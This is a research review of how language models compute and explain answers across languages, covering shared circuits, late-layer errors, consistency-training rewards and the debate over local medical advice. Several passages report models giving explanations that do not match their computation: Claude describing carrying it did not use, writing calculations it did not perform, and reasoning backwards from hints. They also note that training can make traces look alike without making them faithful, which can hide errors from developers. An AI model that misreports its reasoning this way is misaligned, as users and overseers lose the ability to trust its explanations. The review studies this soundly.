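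Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied this in 29 languages and five families of models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They gave a model two prompts that differed only in the pronoun, such as "I" and "she". They then copied the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between words, from the "she" run into the "I" run. To measure the effect, they compared the model's preference for the "she" form over the "I" form:

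recovery = (preference after copying − preference with "I") / (preference with "she" − preference with "I")

Suppose the preference is −2 with "I" and 4 with "she", and copying one head raises it from −2 to 1. Recovery is then 3/6, or 0.5, so that head carries much of the information about the subject. The researchers measured recovery for every head and compared the resulting maps between languages.

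In every family of models, languages that change the verb to match its subject tended to rely on the same attention heads. For a comparison that included languages like Swedish, the researchers used a broader measure, the increase in the correct word's score. On that measure, pairs of languages that both change the verb were much more alike than mixed pairs. In the third person singular, where English verbs need an ending, English became more like the languages that change the verb.

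Some of this contrast arises because Swedish has no ending to choose, so a model writing Swedish has no such computation to share. But even within English, the amount of sharing changed with what the sentence required. Whether a model uses a shared computation therefore depends on the sentence as well as on the model and the languages, and a result for verb endings or opposites can't be assumed to hold for loan decisions.

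The study probably overstates how much is shared in ordinary use. It included only verbs the model got right, in prompts that explicitly asked for a conjugation. It also covered only attention heads, and other parts of the model may process the information differently in each language.

### How shared concepts can lead to different answers

If a model's middle layers share concepts across languages, it should give the same answer in every language. It can fail to do so by losing the answer at the last stage. When Wang and colleagues asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese for Toronto. On average, for questions the model got wrong, the correct answer rose in the middle layers and a wrong answer overtook it near the end. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a Spanish case in which "London" ranked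 high inside the model but "Londres" did not.

To repair this, Wang and colleagues skipped the last layers and replaced them with a simple formula fitted to questions the model had answered correctly. If h is the list of numbers at a late layer, the replacement for the final list is

final list ≈ A × h + b

with one A and b for each language. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. That removes only about 15% of the errors in each model, so either the formula repairs the last stage imperfectly or most errors arise earlier.

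Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, asked Llama-3.2-3B questabout currencies, religions, musicians and other subjects in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. It answered only 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of its errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers and was then lost. In the other 78.3%, the correct answer never ranked first, even in English, so most errors arose earlier.

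The two studies differ on this partly because they examined different errors. Wang and colleagues focused on questions the model answered correctly in English, for which the right answer is more likely to appear in the middle layers. Lu and colleagues counted every error, including those on facts the model may not have known in any language.

Some of the early failures seem to come from a weak representation of the question. To complete "The main religion in Thailand is", the model first has to represent that the question is about religion. At layer 16, the English word for the kind of fact requested was the top prediction for 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in other languages. Adding activity from prompts that contained five worked examples strengthened this step and produced more correct answers. A second adjustment, taken from translation tasks, raised the share of correct English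 answers that remained correct through the last stage from 40% to 68%. Together, the two adjustments raised accuracy by an average of 19 points.

Harrasse and colleagues found that their models split Arabic words into many small fragments and used the first few layers to put them back together, which left fewer layers for working out the meaning.

These failures complicate the three hypotheses about why reasons differ, because two of them could be true of the same reply. Suppose someone asks LLaMA2 to explain why it chose Toronto. The word "Toronto" is now in the model's context, and the model might write that the largest city is the seat of government. The computation would have been shared with English up to the last few layers, as the first hypothesis holds, and the model would have made its explanation fit the answer, as the third holds.

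### The arithmetic case

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. In the first, which estimates the size of the sum, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, which works out the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5, as if the model had memorised an addition table. The two paths combine to give 95.

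Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. They had traced the answer in that conversation and found the same two paths as before.

This example compares a stated explanation with the computation it is supposed to describe, so the mismatch is visible in a single case. Tests that edit a trace or delete evidence have to infer faithfulness from changes in the answer. The explanation is partly right, since both the model and the school method combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5. But the explanation describes carrying, which the tracing did not find, and leaves out the estimate. The tracing method captures only part of what the model does, so it could have missed a carrying step, but that wouldn't account for the missing estimate.

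Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people have written, and separately learns to do them by whatever internal method gives the right result. If so, its explanation in each language should follow what people write in that language. Subtraction would be a good test, because schools in different countries have taught different written methods. A model might use one method internally but describe a second in German and a third in English.

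Claude's written reasoning can match its computation on some problems and not on others. Anthropic reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, features for the square root of 64 were active, as the written steps implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning included a calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had taken place. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. Anthropic does not report repeating these tests in other languages.

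### From single words to whole explanations

The evidence for shared computation comes almost entirely from single words, simple facts and verb endings. None of it shows that the shared part of a model produces a multi-step rationale. A reasoning trace may contain hundreds of words, and the model chooses each one based on the words before it. In the egg-farm problem, the English solution began with the number of eggs in a week and the Bengali one with the price of an egg. Even if every concept in both solutions were shared, the model would have been continuing from different text after the first step. A model could therefore share concepts across languages and still produce the differences between traces that Sun and colleagues found.

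Liu and colleagues came closest to studying longer reasoning. They used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer from layer to layer while R1-Qwen models worked on maths problems in 11 languages. The rank changed in a very similar way in every language. The models' internal activity was closer to their activity in English when they worked in languages such as German and Chinese than when they worked in Telugu. The researchers conclude that reasoning follows a path centred on English.

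The curves can't establish this, because the answers were numerals, which are the same in all 11 languages. They also follow only the final answer. Both egg-farm solutions end in 294, so their curves could look alike even though the steps differ. The similarity to English is more relevant, but it could be partly because the traces are about the same problem.

Other work on longer text is more tentative. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that an English paragraph and its French translation shared more active features in the last sentence than in the first, which suggests that the model builds a common representation as it reads. They describe the result as preliminary, and it concerns text the model read rather than reasons it wrote. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens only to the first fragment of each reasoning trace.

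Researchers could look for features that represent reasoning itself and check whether they are the same in each language, but such features are hard to identify. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and Liang (2026) tested features that were more active in reasoning than in other text. Depending on the model and data, between 45% and 90% of these features also became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. A feature that responds to a word like "therefore" would be active in reasoning traces in every language, even if the arguments differed.

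A more direct test could build on another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its internal features went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. They did this only in English and looked only at the answer. Researchers could make the same replacement in English and Hindi, keep it in place while the model explains its answer, and check which state each explanation names. If the model answered Sacramento in both languages but its Hindi explanation still placed Dallas in Texas, the shared step would have produced the Hindi answer but not the reason given for it.

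## Training models to agree, and when agreement is wanted

Developers can train a model to agree across languages without knowing why its answers differ. They can reward it for giving the same answer in each language, or for writing similar reasoning. A model could earn either reward without its stated reasons becoming more faithful. People disagree about whether a model should always give the same answer in every language.

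### Rewarding the same answer

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, trained models on 1,000 English school maths problems without using the correct answers. The model translated each problem into the other languages itself, then answered it 32 times in each language. Each answer y earned a reward based on how common it was:

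reward = log q(y)

In the main version, q(y) is the share of answers, pooled across the languages, that equal y. Suppose half of the pooled answers to the egg-farm problem are $294 and a fifth are $252. An attempt ending in $294 gets a reward of log 0.5, or −0.69, and one ending in $252 gets −1.61, so training makes $294 more common in every language. If the wrong answer, $252, had been the most common, training would have made it more common instead.

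Elhady and colleagues also tried two other targets. One used only the model's English answers to calculate q, with a minimum of 0.01 to avoid taking the log of zero. The other used only answers in the same language as the attempt, so it didn't compare languages at all. These are average accuracies on MGSM for two Qwen2.5 models:

| Target | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
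| Before this training | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| Answers in the same language | 38.7% | 48.8% |
| English answers | 40.4% | 61.0% |
| Pooled answers | 40.9% | 59.6% |

Most of the smaller model's gain came without any comparison between languages, but the comparison mattered much more for the larger model. A 14-billion-parameter model improved the most with pooled answers, from 55.2% to 76.9%. Another copy of that model, trained only on English worked solutions, reached 75.6%, but it mostly reasoned in English and wrote about three times as much text.

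Some of these gains may come from answers that became easier to score. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model supposedly solved 40.2% of the Spanish problems, fewer than the much smaller model's 48.8%, and only 49.2% of the Chinese ones. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, report 83.6% for the same model on Chinese problems from GSM8K, the collection MGSM was drawn from. Peter and colleagues had already found that the program that reads MGSM answers could cause large errors. A reward for matching answers would also teach a model to write them in a form the program can read.

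*Align to the Pivot* (2026) describes a simpler reward that uses English as the standard. An answer scores 1 if it matches the English answer, 0.1 if it doesn't, and 0 if its format is wrong.

Liu and colleagues worked mainly with multiple-choice questions and adjusted the probability of each option. Their training aims for

new probability ∝ probability in this language × (probability in the other language)^β

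where β controls how strongly the other language affects this one. Suppose a model gives Ottawa a probability of 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Hindi, and Toronto gets the rest. With β = 1 in both directions, the products are 0.32 for Ottawa and 0.12 for Toronto, so Ottawa's new probability is 0.73 in both languages. The more confident language has more influence, which helps only if its confidence is justified.

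The method raised consistency in all the main comparisons, usually with equal or better accuracy. Results for English and Swahili show what can go wrong:

| Which language has more influence | Consistency (RankC) | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | | |
| Equal influence | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |
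| English | 56.6 | Slightly higher | +4.2 points |

The model's answers were most consistent across languages when Swahili had more influence, but largely because the model got more English questions wrong. Choosing a setting by consistency alone would therefore have meant choosing the worst one.

### Rewarding the same steps

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, rewarded models for reasoning in other languages as they do in English. For each problem, they picked one of the model's own correct English traces at random. DeepSeek-V3, acting as a judge, listed its key intermediate results and looked for mathematical equivalents in the new trace:

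alignment score = English results found in the other trace / all key results in the English trace

Suppose the judge finds five key results in the English solution to the egg-farm problem: 252 eggs a day, $2 a dozen, 1,764 eggs a week, 147 dozen, and $294. The Bengali solution also contains the 252 eggs, the $2 and the $294, but it calculates the price of one egg and the income for one day instead of the weekly number of eggs and dozens. It has three of the five results, so its alignment score is 3/5, or 0.6.

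An attempt in the wrong language or format earns −1. Otherwise,

reward = correctness × (1 + alignment score)

where correctness is 1 or 0. The Bengali solution would earn 1.6, while a Bengali translation of the English solution would earn 2. Zhang and colleagues compared attempts within a group, as DeepSeek did. If half the attempts earned 2 and half 1.6, the average would be 1.8 and the standard deviation 0.2. The original Bengali method would then have an advantage of (1.6 − 1.8)/0.2 = −1, so training would make it less likely even though it is correct.

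Zhang and colleagues trained two models in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, then tested them on competition and other maths problems in ten languages. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had these average results after one round of training:

| Version | Correct, in the language of the question | Correct, in any language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 37.3% |
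| Full reward | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Without the alignment score | 34.4% | 35.8% |
| Without the language penalty | 9.3% | 50.5% |

After a second round, the first figure rose to 40.7%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the same measure rose from 18.0% to 62.2% over the two rounds.

Most of the improvement in the first column came from getting the model to use the right language. The alignment score added only about 2.5 points, and some of that could be because the researchers tested many checkpoints from each training run and picked the best. With a smaller model as judge, the figure was 32.9%, worse than with no alignment score.

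The model was much more accurate without the language penalty, but it used English to answer nearly every question that wasn't in Chinese. Li and colleagues added a language reward to the training of Qwen3-4B and found almost no loss of accuracy, so how much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in the user's language seems to depend on the model and how developers train it.

### More faithful or only more alike

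The alignment score measures what a trace contains, but not whether the model used it. A model could learn to write "1,764 eggs" and "147 dozen" in its Bengali solution and still calculate the answer from the daily income, as before. The trace would get a perfect score even though the model didn't use those two results to reach the answer.

Editing the traces would help distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one uses the alignment score, then remove or change the matching steps in each language. If the alignment training made the traces more faithful, the answers should depend more on those steps. If the traces became more alike but the answers depended on them no more than before, the training would have changed only the text.

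Zhao and colleagues made edits of this kind on models without this training. A model that is better at arithmetic may correct a wrong number instead of copying it, so researchers would need to remove steps as well as corrupt them, and compare models of similar accuracy. They could also run a hint test in each language.

None of these training studies ran such a test. Elhady and colleagues measured only the agreement and accuracy of final answers, and Liu and colleagues mostly used questions with no written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had both versions of the model needed for the comparison, but they report only accuracy and language, not whether the alignment score made traces more alike on new problems.

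Training for agreement also makes agreement less useful as evidence. Before training, a difference between a Hindi answer and an English one can alert a developer to a problem. After training, the problem may remain without the difference that could have revealed it, particularly if the most common answer across languages was wrong.

### Steering a model in use

Developers can also change a model's answers without retraining it for each purpose. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would if someone asked them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. One method instructed the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the target population, and another steered its internal activity. For comparison, Manev trained small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

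All three methods usually moved the English answers in the intended direction on facts for which the model's answers had differed between languages. In one Bulgarian test, the average distance from the Bulgarian answers fell from 0.583 to 0.490 with the instruction, 0.504 with steering and 0.501 with the adapter.

The instruction had a much wider effect. Manev wrote 50 everyday scenarios in English for each target language. Each scenario offered a choice between an option typical of the target culture and one typical of English-speaking countries. The model originally chose the target culture's option 32.7% of the time. The instruction raised this to 86.0%, but steering left it at 33.3% and the adapter at 32.7%.

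Steering also damaged answers that needed no correction. In one setting, it worsened the results for 182 ordinary Bulgarian facts and improved them for 36. Manev concludes that the model is inconsistent partly because it has learned the other answer but doesn't choose it when the question is in English. The scenarios are only moderate evidence for this, because a model told to take a German perspective may choose the German option just to follow the instruction. Instructions also have the practical advantage that an auditor can read them, whereas steering changes the model's internal activity and leaves no explanation in the text.

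### One user asking in several languages

Sometimes the user's culture is already clear. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives the example of a model whose instructions say that the user is British. When the user asks an everyday question about literature, the model names Shakespeare if the question is in English and Cervantes if it is in Spanish.

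Three models answered multiple-choice questions in eight languages. For each question, the target was the option the model chose in the most languages, provided that it chose that option in at least two and there was no tie. The model was then trained to prefer the target in every language. This method did not require labeled correct answers or use any one language as the reference.

To measure consistency, Resck and colleagues used a score that corrects for chance:

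κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An unreadable reply counts as disagreeing with every other reply, so it can't inflate the score as refusals could in Barmettler's referendum study.

Without a stated nationality, training raised κ by 0.07 to 0.10. But Resck and colleagues say that adapting to the language is often appropriate when nothing else identifies the user, so this gain isn't necessarily an improvement. The results with a stated nationality are more relevant. These are averages over eight nationalities:

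| Model | κ before training | κ after training | Answers matching the stated country, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.324 | 0.409 | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.424 | 0.473 | 49.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.618 | 0.664 | 58.4% | 55.9% |

The training made Llama more consistent but less likely to give an answer that fitted the user's country. Llama also lost 7.8 points on a test of cultural knowledge about the countries in its training data. A gentler version of the training, which took the model's confidence into account, recovered about three quarters of the loss in answers that fitted the user's country and at least two thirds of the loss on the cultural knowledge test.

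Resck and colleagues suggest that Llama's performance fell most because its answers depended most on the culture associated with the prompt's language. They used the logit lens on the models without their additional training and found that answers typical of that culture became more common in the late layers. They leave open whether their training changes the internal representations behind the inconsistency or only the behaviour. They compared answers rather than explanations, so the results don't show whether the model's reasons for choosing Shakespeare became more faithful.

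### The same advice or local advice

Knowing that a user is British may settle which author to name, but many questions don't include that information. Bui and colleagues describe two opposing approaches in research on medical AI. One treats a correct answer as correct in every language, so any difference is an error. Its supporters point out that wrong medical information can kill. They add that online health information is often worse in languages other than English, so a Hindi speaker who gets different advice may be getting worse advice.

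The other approach allows answers to vary with local practice. In a 2025 study of a chatbot giving sexual and reproductive health advice to women in India, Dey and colleagues found that suitable answers scored poorly on a widely used benchmark. Dietary advice lost points because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and breastfeeding advice lost points for omitting US federal law. Training a model to match the benchmark's answers would have made it less useful to these women.

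Neither group of researchers has shown which approach leads patients to better decisions. The Indian study showed that the benchmark undervalued local advice, but did not measure what happened to women who followed that advice.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether the language of a medical question should influence the answer. Of these, 170 worked in medicine, 121 in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language technology, and 57 in anthropology. They could choose either that the language should have no influence, because the answer should rest only on current scientific knowledge, or that the answer should follow the medical practices of that language's culture, because language is part of cultural identity.

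Anthropologists favoured adaptation, with at least 75% choosing it in each country. Medical respondents were divided, with 35% choosing adaptation in Germany, 47% in Spain and 57% in the United States. The difference between Germany and the United States was statistically significant. NLP respondents leaned towards consistency, which an average of 61% chose across the three countries, but no country's result differed significantly from an even split.

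Some of these groups were too small to reveal a moderate preference. Only 21 NLP respondents were from Spain, so even a 15–6 split would not have been significant. The group labels are also broad, since the medical group included people who had not yet graduated, and some respondents came from a paid survey platform.

Bui and colleagues suggest that American medical workers may be more aware of cultural differences. As evidence, they report that the United States had the largest share of medical papers on cultural subjects, followed by Spain and then Germany, the same order as in the survey. With only three countries, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

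The wording is a larger problem. A doctor might want advice to follow the guidelines of the patient's country, whatever language the patient speaks, and neither option covers that. The first leaves out local practice, and the second relies on language to identify the culture. Of respondents' 44 relevant comments, 13 expressed the most common view, that the medical content should stay the same while the way of communicating it could change. Another eight objected that language and culture are different.

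### How models answered the survey

Bui and colleagues put the same choice to 11 models in English, German and Spanish, 20 times in each language. These are five of the results when the models had no instructions about profession or country:

| Model | Chose consistency: English | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
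| Phi-4 | 7 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

When asked in Spanish, Aya always said that the language of a question should not affect the answer. When asked in English or German, it always said the opposite. Across all 11 models, average support for consistency was 68% in English, 65% in German and 76% in Spanish. These averages understate how much individual models changed between languages, because some shifted towards consistency and others away from it.

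Giving the models a profession and nationality did not make them reliable substitutes for the people surveyed. When told to answer as medical professionals, they chose consistency 84% of the time in English, compared with 54% for the human respondents averaged over the three countries. In German they chose it less often, 69% of the time, although of the medical workers surveyed, the Germans favoured it most.

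### Adaptation the user can see

Much of the case for local answers depends on where someone is, rather than which language they use. A Spanish-speaking tenant in Texas needs to know Texas law, and a German-speaking patient in Boston may need American medical guidance. Values are harder to assign to a place, since two people in the same city can disagree about how much they owe their parents. The language of a question can suggest the user's location or values, but it doesn't establish either.

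A model that uses the language of a question to infer where the user is can say so. If a doctor asks in German how to assess a patient's risk of fractures, the model could say that it is assuming a practice in a German-speaking country, recommend the assessment tool used there, and mention that American guidelines use a different one. A German-speaking doctor in Boston would see that the assumption was wrong and could ask again. Without the stated assumption, the same recommendation would look like general medical advice.

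Stating the assumption does not justify it. In the shower dispute, for example, the appeal to Chinese family culture was explicit but unfounded. A good justification would have to come from something the user said, either unprompted or in reply to an earlier question from the model.

Users have even less to challenge when the explanation does not reveal a change, such as Gemini's varying advice on the headache or a model's greater leniency when it reasons in Chinese. Researchers can check whether location explains such a difference by stating the same country in every version of the question, as Wong did. Any difference that remains, beyond what chance would produce, cannot be adaptation to that country.

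The reverse check keeps the language fixed and changes the country. If local guidelines differ, the advice should change too, and the explanation should name the guideline that caused the change. A reward for matching answers would suit the first check, where the user's circumstances are the same in every language, but in the second it would train the model to ignore a difference that matters to the patient. Resck and colleagues therefore recommend training for consistency only where the user's stated identity makes the expected culture clear, and checking before release whether the model has started to favour particular countries.
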